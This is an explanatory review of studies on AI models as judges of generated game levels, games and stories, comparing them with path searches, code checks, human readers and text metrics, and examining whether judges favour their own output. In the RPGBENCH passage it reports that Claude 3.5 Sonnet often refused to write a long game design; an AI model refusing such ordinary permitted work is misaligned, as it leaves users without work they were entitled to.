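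The results for solvable puzzles are harder to interpret, because a model scored a point only if it produced a correct solution. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, scored zero on the easy solvable mazes, but it may have called them blocked or given wrong routes. The difference matters because the model recognised 86% of the blocked mazes, and if it called most mazes blocked, that score would not show that it could tell them from solvable ones.

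Solvers can also help to train judges. Peng and colleagues used their collection of puzzles and mathematics problems to train a slightly larger model, Qwen3-4B. The training rewarded correct solutions and correct verdicts of "unsolvable", and penalised the model for calling a solvable problem unsolvable, so that it could not succeed by rejecting everything. The share of unsolvable problems it detected rose from 38.8% to 87.5%, and the share of solvable ones it solved rose from 43.4% to 69.4%.

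### Mazes, and the missing study of tile levels

No published study seems to have had a model score generated tile levels and then checked each level with A*. Word2World reports both model scores and A* results, but only as totals. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) comes closest with its MazeBench test, though its mazes come from an ordinary program rather than a language model. The judge sees a picture of the maze, decides whether the player can reach the treasure, and writes out a shortest route if there is one. Breadth-first search supplies the correct answers. Of the 100 mazes in the main set, 28 have no route, so a judge that called every maze solvable would be right 72% of the time.

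With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 judged 99% of these mazes correctly and GPT-5.4 judged 95% correctly. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 scored 71%, slightly worse than calling every maze open, and it called 25 of the 28 blocked mazes open. Reasoning clearly removed most of these false "open" verdicts, but the exact amount is uncertain. The paper counts 6 of them for GPT-5.4 at medium effort, while 95% accuracy allows only 5 errors of any kind.

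At best, the Claude models did little better than the always-open judge. Opus 4.7 judged 72% to 74% of the mazes correctly, and the older models 60% to 71%. They mainly struggled to read the picture. Opus 4.6 mistook one blocked 9×9 maze for an 11×11 one, misplaced the walls and traced a 14-step route through the real ones. When Rodríguez Salgado supplied the maze as typed symbols instead, Opus 4.7 fully solved 90 of the 100 mazes, up from 31, and Sonnet 4.6 solved 80, up from 2 at the same reasoning effort. For checking tile levels, it is probably better to give a model the text grid, as Word2World does, than a screenshot.

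Large mazes still cause errors. On ten 20×20 mazes, GPT-5.5 recognised all three blocked ones, but it also called an open maze blocked, and on two others it reached its output limit before finishing its answer. Many Word2World maps have about as many tiles as these mazes, though far fewer walls. When the rules are simple enough to program, there is little reason to ask a model about reachability, because a path search gives the answer almost instantly.

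Some studies compare a judge with a rule that resembles a solver but cannot prove anything. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Each gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the contestant has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. The study removed one example from each puzzle and counted the puzzle as unsolvable if a question needed a word that appeared only in that example. In a Pali puzzle, for instance, removing one sentence also removes the only appearance of *hoti*, "is". The rule classed 46 of the 53 damaged puzzles as unsolvable. Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 33 of the 46, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 28 and GPT-5.4 on 23.

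Those poor figures do not show that the judges were wrong about the rest, because the rule is an approximation, as Majmudar and Filatova say. It treats every string of letters between two spaces as a separate word, so it misses cases where a contestant could rebuild the missing word from parts that appear elsewhere. An exhaustive search would remove this doubt.

They also asked the same models to solve the damaged puzzles and to write "N/A" when there wasn't enough information. Gemini 3 Flash had judged 34 of the 53 unsolvable, but when asked to solve them, it declined only two that it had answered in their original form. So a model's attempt to solve a puzzle is no evidence that the puzzle has a solution. Gemini sometimes did as well on puzzles it had judged unsolvable as it had on the originals, possibly because it had seen the published answers in training.

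### When a game runs but breaks its specification

For whole games, researchers mostly compare a judge with a program that measures something different from what the judge rates. The most thorough example is *Spec2Game* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, October 2026). Fourteen models wrote games in Pygame, a Python library, from detailed specifications of 15 games such as Snake, Tetris and Space Invaders. The specifications change some of the usual rules so that a model cannot just reproduce the standard version. In the main comparison, each model wrote every game three times, for a total of 630 projects.

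Ordinary code tests whether each game runs. It makes six checks in a fixed order:

1. The syntax is valid.
2. The required libraries are available.
3. The game creates a window.
4. It handles input events.
5. It runs for about five seconds without failing.
6. It closes when told to.

The executability score is 100 multiplied by the number of checks passed before the first failure, divided by six.

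A judge model, Qwen3-235B with reasoning turned off, then decides how faithfully the game follows its specification. It receives evidence from controlled runs and, where necessary, the source code. It marks a list of checkpoints in five areas: the game's elements, its controls, its rules, how it changes over time, and its goals and endings. Most of this is a matter of adding up marks, but the judge also looks for mechanisms that conflict with the specification and gives each area a deviation level p from 0 to 3. If r is the share of checkpoint marks the game earned in an area, the score for that area is

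C = 100 × max(0, r − p/3)

and the specification score is the average of the five. The deviation level carries a lot of weight. A game that earns 80% of the marks in an area scores 80 with no deviation, but only 47 if the judge sets p to 1.

Two further scores cover code quality and what the player sees. A gate, g, then combines all four. With E for executability, S for specification, Q for code quality and U for user-facing quality, the formulas are

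g = (E − 40) / 20, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Overall = 0.20E + g × (0.50S + 0.15Q + 0.15U)

The gate prevents a judge from giving a high score to attractive code that does not work. The table shows its effect on an invented game with S = 50, Q = 80 and U = 40.

| Checks passed | E | g | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 0.5 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 1 | 56.3 |
| 6 | 100.0 | 1 | 63.0 |

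The gate is fully open after four checks, so a game that crashes within five seconds can keep every point the judges gave it. It loses less than 7 points compared with a game that runs perfectly. Model judges award nearly 70 of the 100 points, so the overall score still depends mostly on them.

Of the 630 projects, 387 passed all six checks, and 87 of those scored below 60 on specification. GPT-5.6 Sol's games scored 99.3 on the run checks but 58.4 on specification, while Qwen3.8 Max's scored 73.3 and 72.9. Overall, the models did well at including the right elements (80.8) and much worse at the rules (45.7) and at goals and endings (44.1). A five-second run would rarely expose a fault in how a game ends.

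The run checks cannot show whether the 87 games break their specifications or the judge was too strict. To test the judge, Cai and colleagues had five human annotators score selected checkpoints on the same scale of 0 to 2. The rank correlation between the annotators' specification scores and the judge's was 0.779 over 243 games. For user-facing quality it was 0.564 over 295 games, but the annotators had answered one question about which move to make next, while the automatic score used two. Matching the questions raised the correlation to 0.692, so part of the apparent disagreement came from measuring slightly different things.

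A correlation of 0.779 is good evidence that the judge can tell better games from worse ones, but it cannot confirm the figure of 87, because a judge that was too strict with every game could have the same correlation.

The judge is a Qwen model, as are three of the fourteen generators. To see whether this mattered, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol also score 27 pairs of games, each with one game by Qwen3.8 Max and one by GPT-5.6 Terra. The Qwen game won 13 pairs under the Qwen judge and 15 under the GPT judge. The two judges picked the same winner in 21 pairs.

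If anything, each judge was slightly harder on its own family, but the test was too small to rule out a preference. The result depends on the six pairs in which the verdict changed. Under the GPT judge, four changed in favour of the Qwen game and two against it. With so few changes, the result would have been statistically significant only if all six had gone the same way. The swap also changed only the judge that scored specification and code. Qwen models still turned the specifications into test actions, wrote the evaluation criteria and judged the screenshots, so any preference at those stages would have affected both sets of scores. The 27 pairs also cover only two generators, and all the games in them passed every run check.

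### Known faults and real players

Researchers can also test judges on examples whose quality they already know. *Real-Time World Crafting* did this with 80 handcrafted scripts that define magic spells and the behaviour of materials such as gas. Half were good, and half were valid code with flaws, which the researchers made by shortening good scripts or replacing parts at random. For spells, a good script outscored a flawed one in 82% to 92% of possible pairs, depending on the criterion, with ties counted as half. This measure is called the *area under the curve*, or AUC, and guessing would give 50%.

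The GPT-4.1 judge was weakest on "structural coherence", meaning whether a script obeys the logical rules of the game's scripting language. This was the criterion closest to something code could check. For materials, where the order of the rules matters, the judge's AUC on it was only 70%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the models' scripts as a second judge, the weighted kappa between the two judges was 0.23 on the structural coherence of materials, but they agreed reasonably well on everything else, with weighted kappas between 0.56 and 0.77. (A weighted kappa counts a near miss on the scale as less serious than a large difference.)

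Random damage is probably easier to detect than a model's own faults, which tend to look plausible. In a harder test of the judge, six people in a pilot study played the game, invented their own spells and materials, and rated the results on three of the judge's four criteria. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.37 for how well the result captured the player's idea and 0.34 for following instructions, but not significantly for emergence, meaning pleasant surprises that go beyond the request.

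These figures are low, but not only because of the judge's mistakes. The players watched each spell go off without knowing anything about its code, while the judge read the code with full documentation but never saw the spell. A player may enjoy a fireball that bounces the wrong way, and players were often more lenient than the judge. With only six players, one generous or harsh rater could also shift the results noticeably. The study supports using the judge to compare generators, which is all the researchers used it for, but not to predict how much a player will enjoy a particular spell.

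Programmatic checks did little to distinguish the models in that study, because nearly every script was valid. Even Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, wrote valid spells at least 98% of the time, partly because the system repaired minor errors. The judge still rated its spells well below those of the larger models.

*RPGBENCH* has a stronger programmatic check. It asks models to design text role-playing games made up of numbers, such as a character's trust in the player, and events that depend on those numbers and change them. The check is a breadth-first search that starts from the opening values, tries every available event and records each new combination of values, up to 10 million. A game is valid if every event can occur and the player can both win and lose.

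In a separate task, models run valid games for a simulated player. Code checks whether the models apply the rules correctly in each round, and GPT-4o judges how interesting the story is. All the models are from 2024 or early 2025.

| Model | Valid games designed (of 100) | Judged interest when running a game (0 to 1) | Rounds without a rule error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 0.72 | 11% |
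| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 0.60 | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33 | 0.54 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38 | 0.50 | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 0.50 | 69% |

Of the eight models that ran games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told the most interesting stories according to the judge but made the most rule errors, so a developer who looked only at the interest score would choose the model least able to keep track of the game's state. The interest score may still be accurate. Claude triggered events correctly more often than any other model, but it often failed to update the numbers afterwards, which a reader of the story might not notice. Claude designed only one valid game itself, as 95 of its 100 attempts failed the format check, often because it refused to write something so long.

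Human readers then rated 20 of the sessions. Across the eight models, the judge's ranking for interest had a Kendall's tau of only 0.11 with theirs. But the readers barely agreed with one another either, at 0.29, partly because their tastes differed. A reader who disliked combat, for example, gave low marks to any session full of it. The readers' average ratings for the eight models all fell between 0.80 and 0.86, so their ranking is close to arbitrary. The judge's scores ranged much more widely, from 0.40 to 0.71, so it distinguished between models that the readers rated about the same.

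### Testing one rule at a time

Reading code and watching short runs both miss faults that appear only deep into a game. A model that plays the game can report these faults, but only if it plays well enough to reach them. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), versions of Claude, Kimi and Qwen each attempted the same 50 mazes, some of which had switches and gates. They succeeded in 6 of the 150 attempts and left 45 of the mazes unsolved. They typically got about halfway to the goal. A developer who took these failures as proof that the levels were broken would wrongly discard 90% of the mazes.

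*GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by starting the game in the situation to be tested, such as a boss fight, instead of playing through to it. The system breaks a game's specification into small claims, each with a starting situation, a short series of actions and an expected result. To test that touching a coin adds ten points, for example, it reads the game's source code, starts the game, and changes the game's memory so that the player stands next to a coin with a score of zero. It then moves the player one step, and a model judges the resulting screenshots and logs. Where the result is a plain number, ordinary code can check it too.

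Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 100 browser games for the test. Three human experts played each game and marked which requirements in the specification it failed to meet, with disagreements settled by majority vote. The system agreed with the experts on 92.2% of these requirements with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 90.2% with Opus 4.6 and 86.6% with Kimi 2.6.

The same models also tried to check the games by playing them, with a program that made them continue until they had covered the whole list or run out of attempts. With this method, GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts on only 58.8% of the rubrics. When it marked a rubric as met, it was right 96.8% of the time, but it often could not reach the part of the game it needed to see. The comparison therefore measures the models' ability to play more than their judgment. Playing also took about two hours per game, compared with seven and a half minutes for the direct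 method.

The 92.2% somewhat overstates how well the new method works, because the system marks a rubric as met unless one of its tests exposes a fault, and most parts of these games worked. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the system never failed anything that the experts had passed, so all of its errors were faults it missed. The published precision of 91.2% implies that the experts failed about 19% of the rubrics and that the system passed about 41% of those, which is its overestimation rate. A judge that passed everything would have scored about 81%. These are rough estimates, because the figures for Kimi imply a somewhat lower share of faults in the same games. Jia and colleagues warn that a pass means only that no test found a violation.

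The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives an overestimation rate of about 51%. Opus was evaluating games it had written, and it missed more faults than GPT-5.4 did. It may have been lenient towards its own work or just worse at writing tests. Distinguishing these explanations would have required games written by GPT-5.4 as well.

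## Do model judges agree with human readers and text metrics on stories?

Researchers have to compare a judge's story scores with readers' opinions because no search can show that a story works. A path search can prove that a game level is broken because the game has fixed rules. Stories have no such rules, and a story may be better if its hero never reaches the goal.

Code can partly check interactive stories. RPGBENCH uses a search to check that every event in a text game can happen. *MedGame* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses code to check the structure of interactive stories that models write from real patients' cases. Every story by Gemini 3 Pro passed this check, but only 58.7% of those by Gemma 3 27B did. A story that passes can still be dull or medically wrong.

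### What code can check

Code can count words reliably. In *SRS-Stories*, Kamzela, Lango and Dušek (2025) had models write stories for language learners, using only words the learner knew plus ten new ones. A program reduced each word to its dictionary form and looked it up in the learner's list. It also measured the story's length and counted how often each new word appeared. In stories in lower-intermediate English, Llama 3.1 70B used 95.4% of the new words, and only 0.64% of its words were not on the list.

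A bad story can pass these checks. An older method, constrained beam search, forces the required new words into the text as the model writes. It included 94.9% of them, but sometimes just listed them out of context. Readers rated its use of the new words 1.24 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for stories from an ordinary prompt.

Other metrics describe style. The simplest measure of *lexical diversity* is the number of different words divided by the total. "The rain fell and the rain fell again" has five different words out of eight, so it scores about 0.63. Long texts repeat more words, so some versions divide the count of different words by the count expected in a random text of the same length. To measure repeated sentence patterns, a program can replace each word with its part of speech and compress the result, which shrinks more when the patterns are more repetitive.

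The *Creativity Index* measures how much of a story's text does not match phrases already on the web. It calculates the share of the story's words that are outside any matching phrase of at least L words, then combines these shares over a range of values of L.

*Perplexity* uses the probabilities that a language model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in light of the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, t<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>N</sub>, the formula is

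PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln P(t<sub>i</sub> | t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>i−1</sub>) )

If the model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Some researchers treat high perplexity as a sign of surprise, but muddled text scores high too.

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested these metrics on 150 film plots written by people and 150 written by models. Perplexity did not separate the two groups, averaging 7.03 for the human plots and 7.36 for the AI ones, with a standard deviation of about 4 in each. The Creativity Index separated them better, but the gap depended on the settings. With one collection of web text, human plots scored 0.72 and AI plots 0.53 when L ran from 5 to 7, but 0.87 and 0.78 when it ran from 5 to 11. Sentence patterns also differed, and models often introduced a twist with some version of "her life takes a turn when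 she meets". These differences help show whether a person or a model wrote a plot, but not how good the plot is.

### Two hundred stories and one judge

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of readers, a judge and text metrics. The researchers took 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a premise. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote 20 stories from other premises on the forum.

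A group of 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions without knowing who had written them. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, also rated them blind. It scored each dimension in a fresh conversation so that its score for fluency, for example, could not influence its score for originality.

| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
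|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
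| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers saw little difference between the two groups of stories. The AI stories had a statistically significant lead only on authenticity and elaboration. The model judge preferred the AI stories on all 11 dimensions, and every difference was significant.

The result shows a preference for AI-written text in general, not self-preference as Tutone and colleagues call it, because Llama wrote none of the stories. A test of self-preference would have to check whether Llama overrates its own stories more than other models' stories. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024, so the result may not apply to newer judges.

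The judge's preference for the AI stories is also uneven. Averaged over the 11 dimensions, the judge scored them 0.40 points higher, compared with 0.14 for the readers. But on overall creativity the gaps were almost the same, 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for the readers. The judge's 0.10 gap is statistically significant because its scores hardly varied. The gap may understate the judge's preference, since an AI story could not score above 5.

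This *ceiling effect* is so severe that the judge gave every AI story full marks on six dimensions, including creativity. The wording of the prompt probably contributed. Readers used a scale from "poor" to "excellent", but the judge's instructions reserved 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality. A story can show clear evidence of creativity without being excellent. The judge also had to rate usefulness, meaning how well the story answers the request, without seeing the request. Its prompt contained only the definition and the story.

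Tutone and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau for the human-written stories to see whether the judge at least ranked them as readers did. It was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The creativity figure depends on very few stories. If the judge gave whole-number scores, an average of 4.90 means that at most ten of the 100 human stories scored below 5 and the rest tied at 5.

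The readers' scores are also an imprecise standard. Each story received only about 2.2 ratings, so one unusual reader could change its average considerably. About 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers. Every story was available in both Italian and English, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written ones. Many readers may therefore have rated a model's version of a human story, which could have made the human and model stories seem more alike.

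Text metrics did no better than the judge on creativity. Over all 200 stories, the Creativity Index had a Spearman correlation of only 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings. Perplexity correlated at −0.23 with effectiveness, so readers slightly preferred more predictable text. The highest correlation was 0.29, between repeated sentence patterns and elaboration. The judge's 0.31 on elaboration is a Kendall's tau, which is usually lower than Spearman's correlation on the same data, so the judge's lead is probably larger than these two figures suggest.

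### Where judges did better

A pairwise comparison avoids the ceiling, because the judge has to choose even if it thinks both stories are excellent. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, used this format on 2,480 pairs of stories from the same Reddit forum, with readers' upvotes deciding which story was better. They took several steps to make the votes a fair measure:

1. They removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes.
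2. They removed pairs in which the vote totals differed by less than 25%.
3. They kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one, since older posts have had longer to collect votes.
4. They balanced the lengths, because the longer story had won about 65% of the time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the judges without special training, agreeing with the votes on 73% of pairs. Other leading models of the time scored around 70%, and small open models scored 56% to 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

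Fein and colleagues then trained small models on 43,827 older pairs. One type of trained judge gives each story a score r and learns to predict that readers will prefer story A to story B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

The best of these, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreed with the votes on 78% of pairs. A second type, which only names the winner, did about as well, but its accuracy fell to 72% when it was trained to write out its reasoning first.

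An accuracy of 73% is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 on Kendall's scale, twice the 0.23 for creativity in the 200-story study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because LitBench leaves out close contests. The votes also reflect the tastes of one forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke. Since people wrote all the stories, the benchmark can't be used to test whether judges prefer AI-written text.

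Not every judge has that preference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the human film plots in the study by Lu and colleagues an average of 2.69 out of 5 and the AI ones 2.02. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen human plot would score higher than a randomly chosen AI plot about three times in four. But when Lu and colleagues counted a plot as creative only if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality, three of the 300 plots passed. All three were by people, but the other 147 human plots failed, so the judge's accuracy with this fixed pass mark was 51%, barely better than guessing, even though it could compare the two groups fairly well.

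Wu and colleagues report the highest agreement with people. GPT-5.2 rated their medical stories from 1 to 10, and on 50 cases its scores had an average correlation of 0.81 with those of three experts with medical doctorates. No GPT model had written the stories, so this was not self-evaluation.

Their task was quite different from judging fiction. Only one of the eight criteria concerned the quality of the narrative. The others included the accuracy of the diagnosis and treatment, the use of approved characters and the quality of the feedback to students. The judge could compare the story with the original patient summary, and had a written description of what every score from 1 to 10 meant. The stories also came from models of very different ability, and a high correlation is easier to get when quality varies widely.

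In a second task, which Wu and colleagues call "story direction", the models had to plan the game's pictures by choosing the right character, background and image tool for each scene. GPT-5.2's correlation with two game developers was 0.61, again on 50 cases. The result is useful to developers who want to check production plans, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a judge can recognise a good story, because the task, despite its name, has little to do with plot.

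Agreement can also depend on the language. In the study by Kamzela and colleagues, ratings from the judge, Qwen2.5 72B, correlated with readers' ratings at 0.51 for coherence and 0.46 for interest on English stories, but at −0.15 and 0.07 on Polish ones. The true Polish correlations could be somewhat higher, because each story had a single reader and there were only 50 Polish stories. Including stories generated with constrained beam search may also have raised the English correlations, because their grammar was noticeably worse, which made them easy to mark down.

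### Expert and ordinary readers

A model judge's agreement with human readers can depend on which readers the researchers ask. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, collected stories of about five sentences from 60 people and 60 models. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", in an unusual way. The human experts were two psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing. The model judges were versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 that are now well out of date.

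| Raters | Creativity, human stories | Creativity, AI stories | Authors correctly identified as human or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| 96 non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Three model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The model judges and the ordinary readers preferred the same group, while the experts preferred the other. If the study had used only one kind of human rater, its conclusion about the model judges' taste would have depended on which kind it chose.

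The text metrics agreed with the experts. Human stories scored higher on novelty, surprise and diversity, while AI stories used more words and more complex sentences. Ismayilzada and colleagues then tested which metrics predicted each group's ratings. The best predictor of a high expert rating was how much a story differed in meaning from the other stories written from the same three words. For non-experts and model judges, this difference predicted a lower rating, and more distinct words predicted a higher one.

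The judges may have been responding to more than word count. The AI stories were wordier and more alike, and the analysis did not control for who wrote each story. Anything else that made raters prefer the AI stories would therefore also make wordiness appear to matter.

Taste aside, the experts also had the advantage of each reading all 431 stories in the final set, while a non-expert read about 14 on average. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, and no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories. Someone who has read hundreds of these stories will notice the repetition, but a judge that sees one story at a time cannot. The experts could also nearly always recognise the AI-written stories, and may have marked them down for that reason.

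### How much readers agree with one another

Even experts often disagree about a particular story. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), creative-writing specialists turned the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a 1960s psychological test, into 14 rubrics for short stories. One is for judging whether the writer makes the fictional world believable to the senses. Ten other experts, including writing lecturers and literary agents, then applied the rubrics to 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Three experts judged each story.

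The experts' agreement averaged 0.41 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It ranged from 0.27 on whether a story was coherent to 0.66 on whether its theme was original. The experts agreed more on how many rubrics a story met, with a correlation of 0.69. Two experts might disagree about a story's ending or characters and still reach a similar total.

The experts' agreement of 0.41 might have been even lower if the stories had been of similar quality. The *New Yorker* stories met 84.7% of the rubrics, compared with 30.0% for Claude's, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. With such a large gap, the experts could often have agreed just by recognizing the professional stories.

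The three models that wrote the AI stories also served as judges. Their average kappas with the experts' majority verdict were 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude. Expert disagreement cannot explain results that low. These 2023 models could not even separate the *New Yorker* stories from the others, since a judge that passed every *New Yorker* story on every rubric and failed all the others would have scored well above zero.

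More recent judges come closer to agreeing with readers as much as readers agree with each other. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rated 200 retold stories on four qualities, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three readers' ratings. One reader's ratings had an average correlation of 0.40 with the median of the other two. Two small open models built for judging did worse than Gemini, at 0.25 and 0.30.

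So Gemini matched the group's opinion about as well as another reader would. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because a median of three readers is steadier than a median of two. Gemini also has plenty of room to improve. Given how much these readers agree, the standard formulas for averaged ratings imply that a judge that knew their shared opinion exactly would score roughly 0.77.

*Spoiler Alert* (2026) collected yes-or-no verdicts on 600 predicted story endings and found that a model judge agreed with readers less than readers agreed with each other. Two readers gave the same verdict 70.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.395, and the judge's kappa with individual readers was about 0.13 lower. One possible reason is that the judge rejected endings over small details when a reader would have recognised the same main event.

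### Ranking the writers instead of the stories

Model judges can be better at comparing story-writing systems than at scoring single stories, as in the Chatbot Arena comparisons. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) found only weak correlations with human ratings on single stories. When it averaged ratings over more than 1,000 stories to compare systems, the correlation with human ratings was 0.70 for one judge, the open model Beluga-13B, while older text metrics reached 0.57. That difference was not statistically significant, so the study is stronger evidence that averaging helps than that the judge is better than the metrics.

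However, averaging cannot separate models whose stories all received the same score from a judge. In the 200-story study, Llama gave a 5 for creativity to all 100 stories by GPT-5.2, DeepSeek, Mistral, Claude and Gemini, so the five models tied.

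## Do models overrate their own output, or is it simply better?

A model that gives its own work the highest marks may be biased, or it may have done the best work. Suppose a judge passes 92 of its own 100 game levels and 70 of a rival's 100. If a path search finds that 90 and 68 are playable, the judge passed two too many from each model, and its own levels are better. If the search finds that 80 and 68 are playable, the judge overrated its own levels by 12 and the rival's by 2. The judge's marks are the same in both cases, so they cannot reveal self-preference alone. Researchers need a second measure of quality, and much of the disagreement about self-preference comes from which measure they choose.

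### Other models as the reference

The *DBG score* takes its second measure from other models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had a judge compare its own answers with a rival's. They then put the same pairs to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and used their combined verdict as the "gold" judgment. The score is a simple difference:

DBG = (win rate the judge gives its own answers) − (win rate the gold judgment gives them)

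A score above zero suggests self-preference. On 500 general requests, Qwen2.5 72B's answers had a 54.5% win rate over those of Llama 3.1 70B according to the gold judgment. Qwen gave its own answers 52.3%, so it underrated itself by 2.2 points. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so it overrated itself by 4.5 points. Without the gold judgment, the two models' ratings would suggest that Qwen slightly favoured itself.

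Small models had much higher DBG scores than large ones. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 14B scored 2.1 points and Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7. The 0.5B model's score may have little to do with self-preference. If its answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it picks winners at random, it will give itself a 50% win rate and a DBG score of 42 points without favouring its own answers.

The score also shrinks when the judge's answers are far better than the rival's, because a win rate near 100% has little room to rise. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, gave itself a win rate of 93.0%, compared with 92.4% under the gold judgment, a difference of 0.6 points. Qwen2.5 32B, which shares its base model, gave itself 62.8% instead of 60.2%, a difference of 2.6 points. The two models are much closer when the increase is measured in odds. QwQ raised its wins per loss by 9%, from 12.2 to 13.3, and Qwen2.5 raised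 its own by 12%, from 1.51 to 1.69.

To check the gold judgment, the researchers had people compare 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. The larger Llama's win rate was 63% in the human judgments and 66% in the gold judgment, and the human and gold judgments agreed on 74% of the individual pairs. That is close enough to show that a score of 40 points is real, but not to determine whether a large model has a bias of 2 points, because the gold judgment may itself be wrong by that much. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

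Comparing the judges with one another takes less work. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) trained small models to give writers feedback on their stories. Three larger models, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, then picked the more constructive of two pieces of feedback. The models that wrote the feedback included a smaller one from each judge's family. If the Gemma judge ranks the smaller Gemma model's feedback higher than the other two judges do, the difference is a preference for its own family.

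Stahl and colleagues found only minor preferences of this kind. The three judges agreed moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters, was 0.46. But like any comparison between judges, this method cannot detect a preference that all three share.

Human ratings could reveal whether judges share a taste with related models. Five people with writing or editing experience rated 600 pieces of feedback, but all of it came from versions of Gemma or from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the ratings cannot show whether the Llama and Qwen judges favoured models from their own families. The ratings are mildly reassuring about Gemma, because people found the ordinary Gemma model's feedback more constructive than Gemini's (3.55 against 3.19 out of 5), and the three judges ranked the two in the same order.

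### Questions with a right answer

Answers to mathematics, factual and coding questions can be checked without relying on other models for a gold judgment. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open models from 2024 compare their own answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o. To measure bias, they kept only the questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. They then measured how often a judge was right when it preferred its own answer, and how often it preferred its own answer when that answer was wrong.

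On mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B was right in 97% of the cases where it preferred its own answer, but it also preferred its own answer in 86% of the cases where it was wrong. Both figures can be high because it was seldom wrong. For example, it might answer 200 such questions and get 7 wrong. If it preferred its own answer on 190 of the 193 it got right and on 6 of the 7 it got wrong, it would be right in 190 of the 196 cases where it chose itself (97%), but it would also have chosen 86% of its wrong answers.

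Models that answered more accurately also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for code. But these stronger models also tended to prefer their own wrong answers more often, especially on mathematics and facts. A developer who uses a strong model to choose between its own output and a rival's will therefore get good results on average, but the errors will be concentrated in cases where the rival's output was better, which are the only cases where the choice could have improved the result.

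The 86% still does not prove that Qwen favours its own work. A strong model gets few questions wrong, but when it judges answers to those questions, it may repeat its faulty reasoning and pick the wrong answer whoever wrote it.

### The same mistake by another author

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests that explanation with a control called the "evaluator quality baseline". Suppose Qwen answers a question wrongly and a rival answers it correctly. If Qwen, as judge, votes for its own answer, the usual test counts that as self-preference. The control replaces Qwen's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and Qwen judges again. Self-preference is then measured by how much more often Qwen votes for its own wrong answers than for the other model's.

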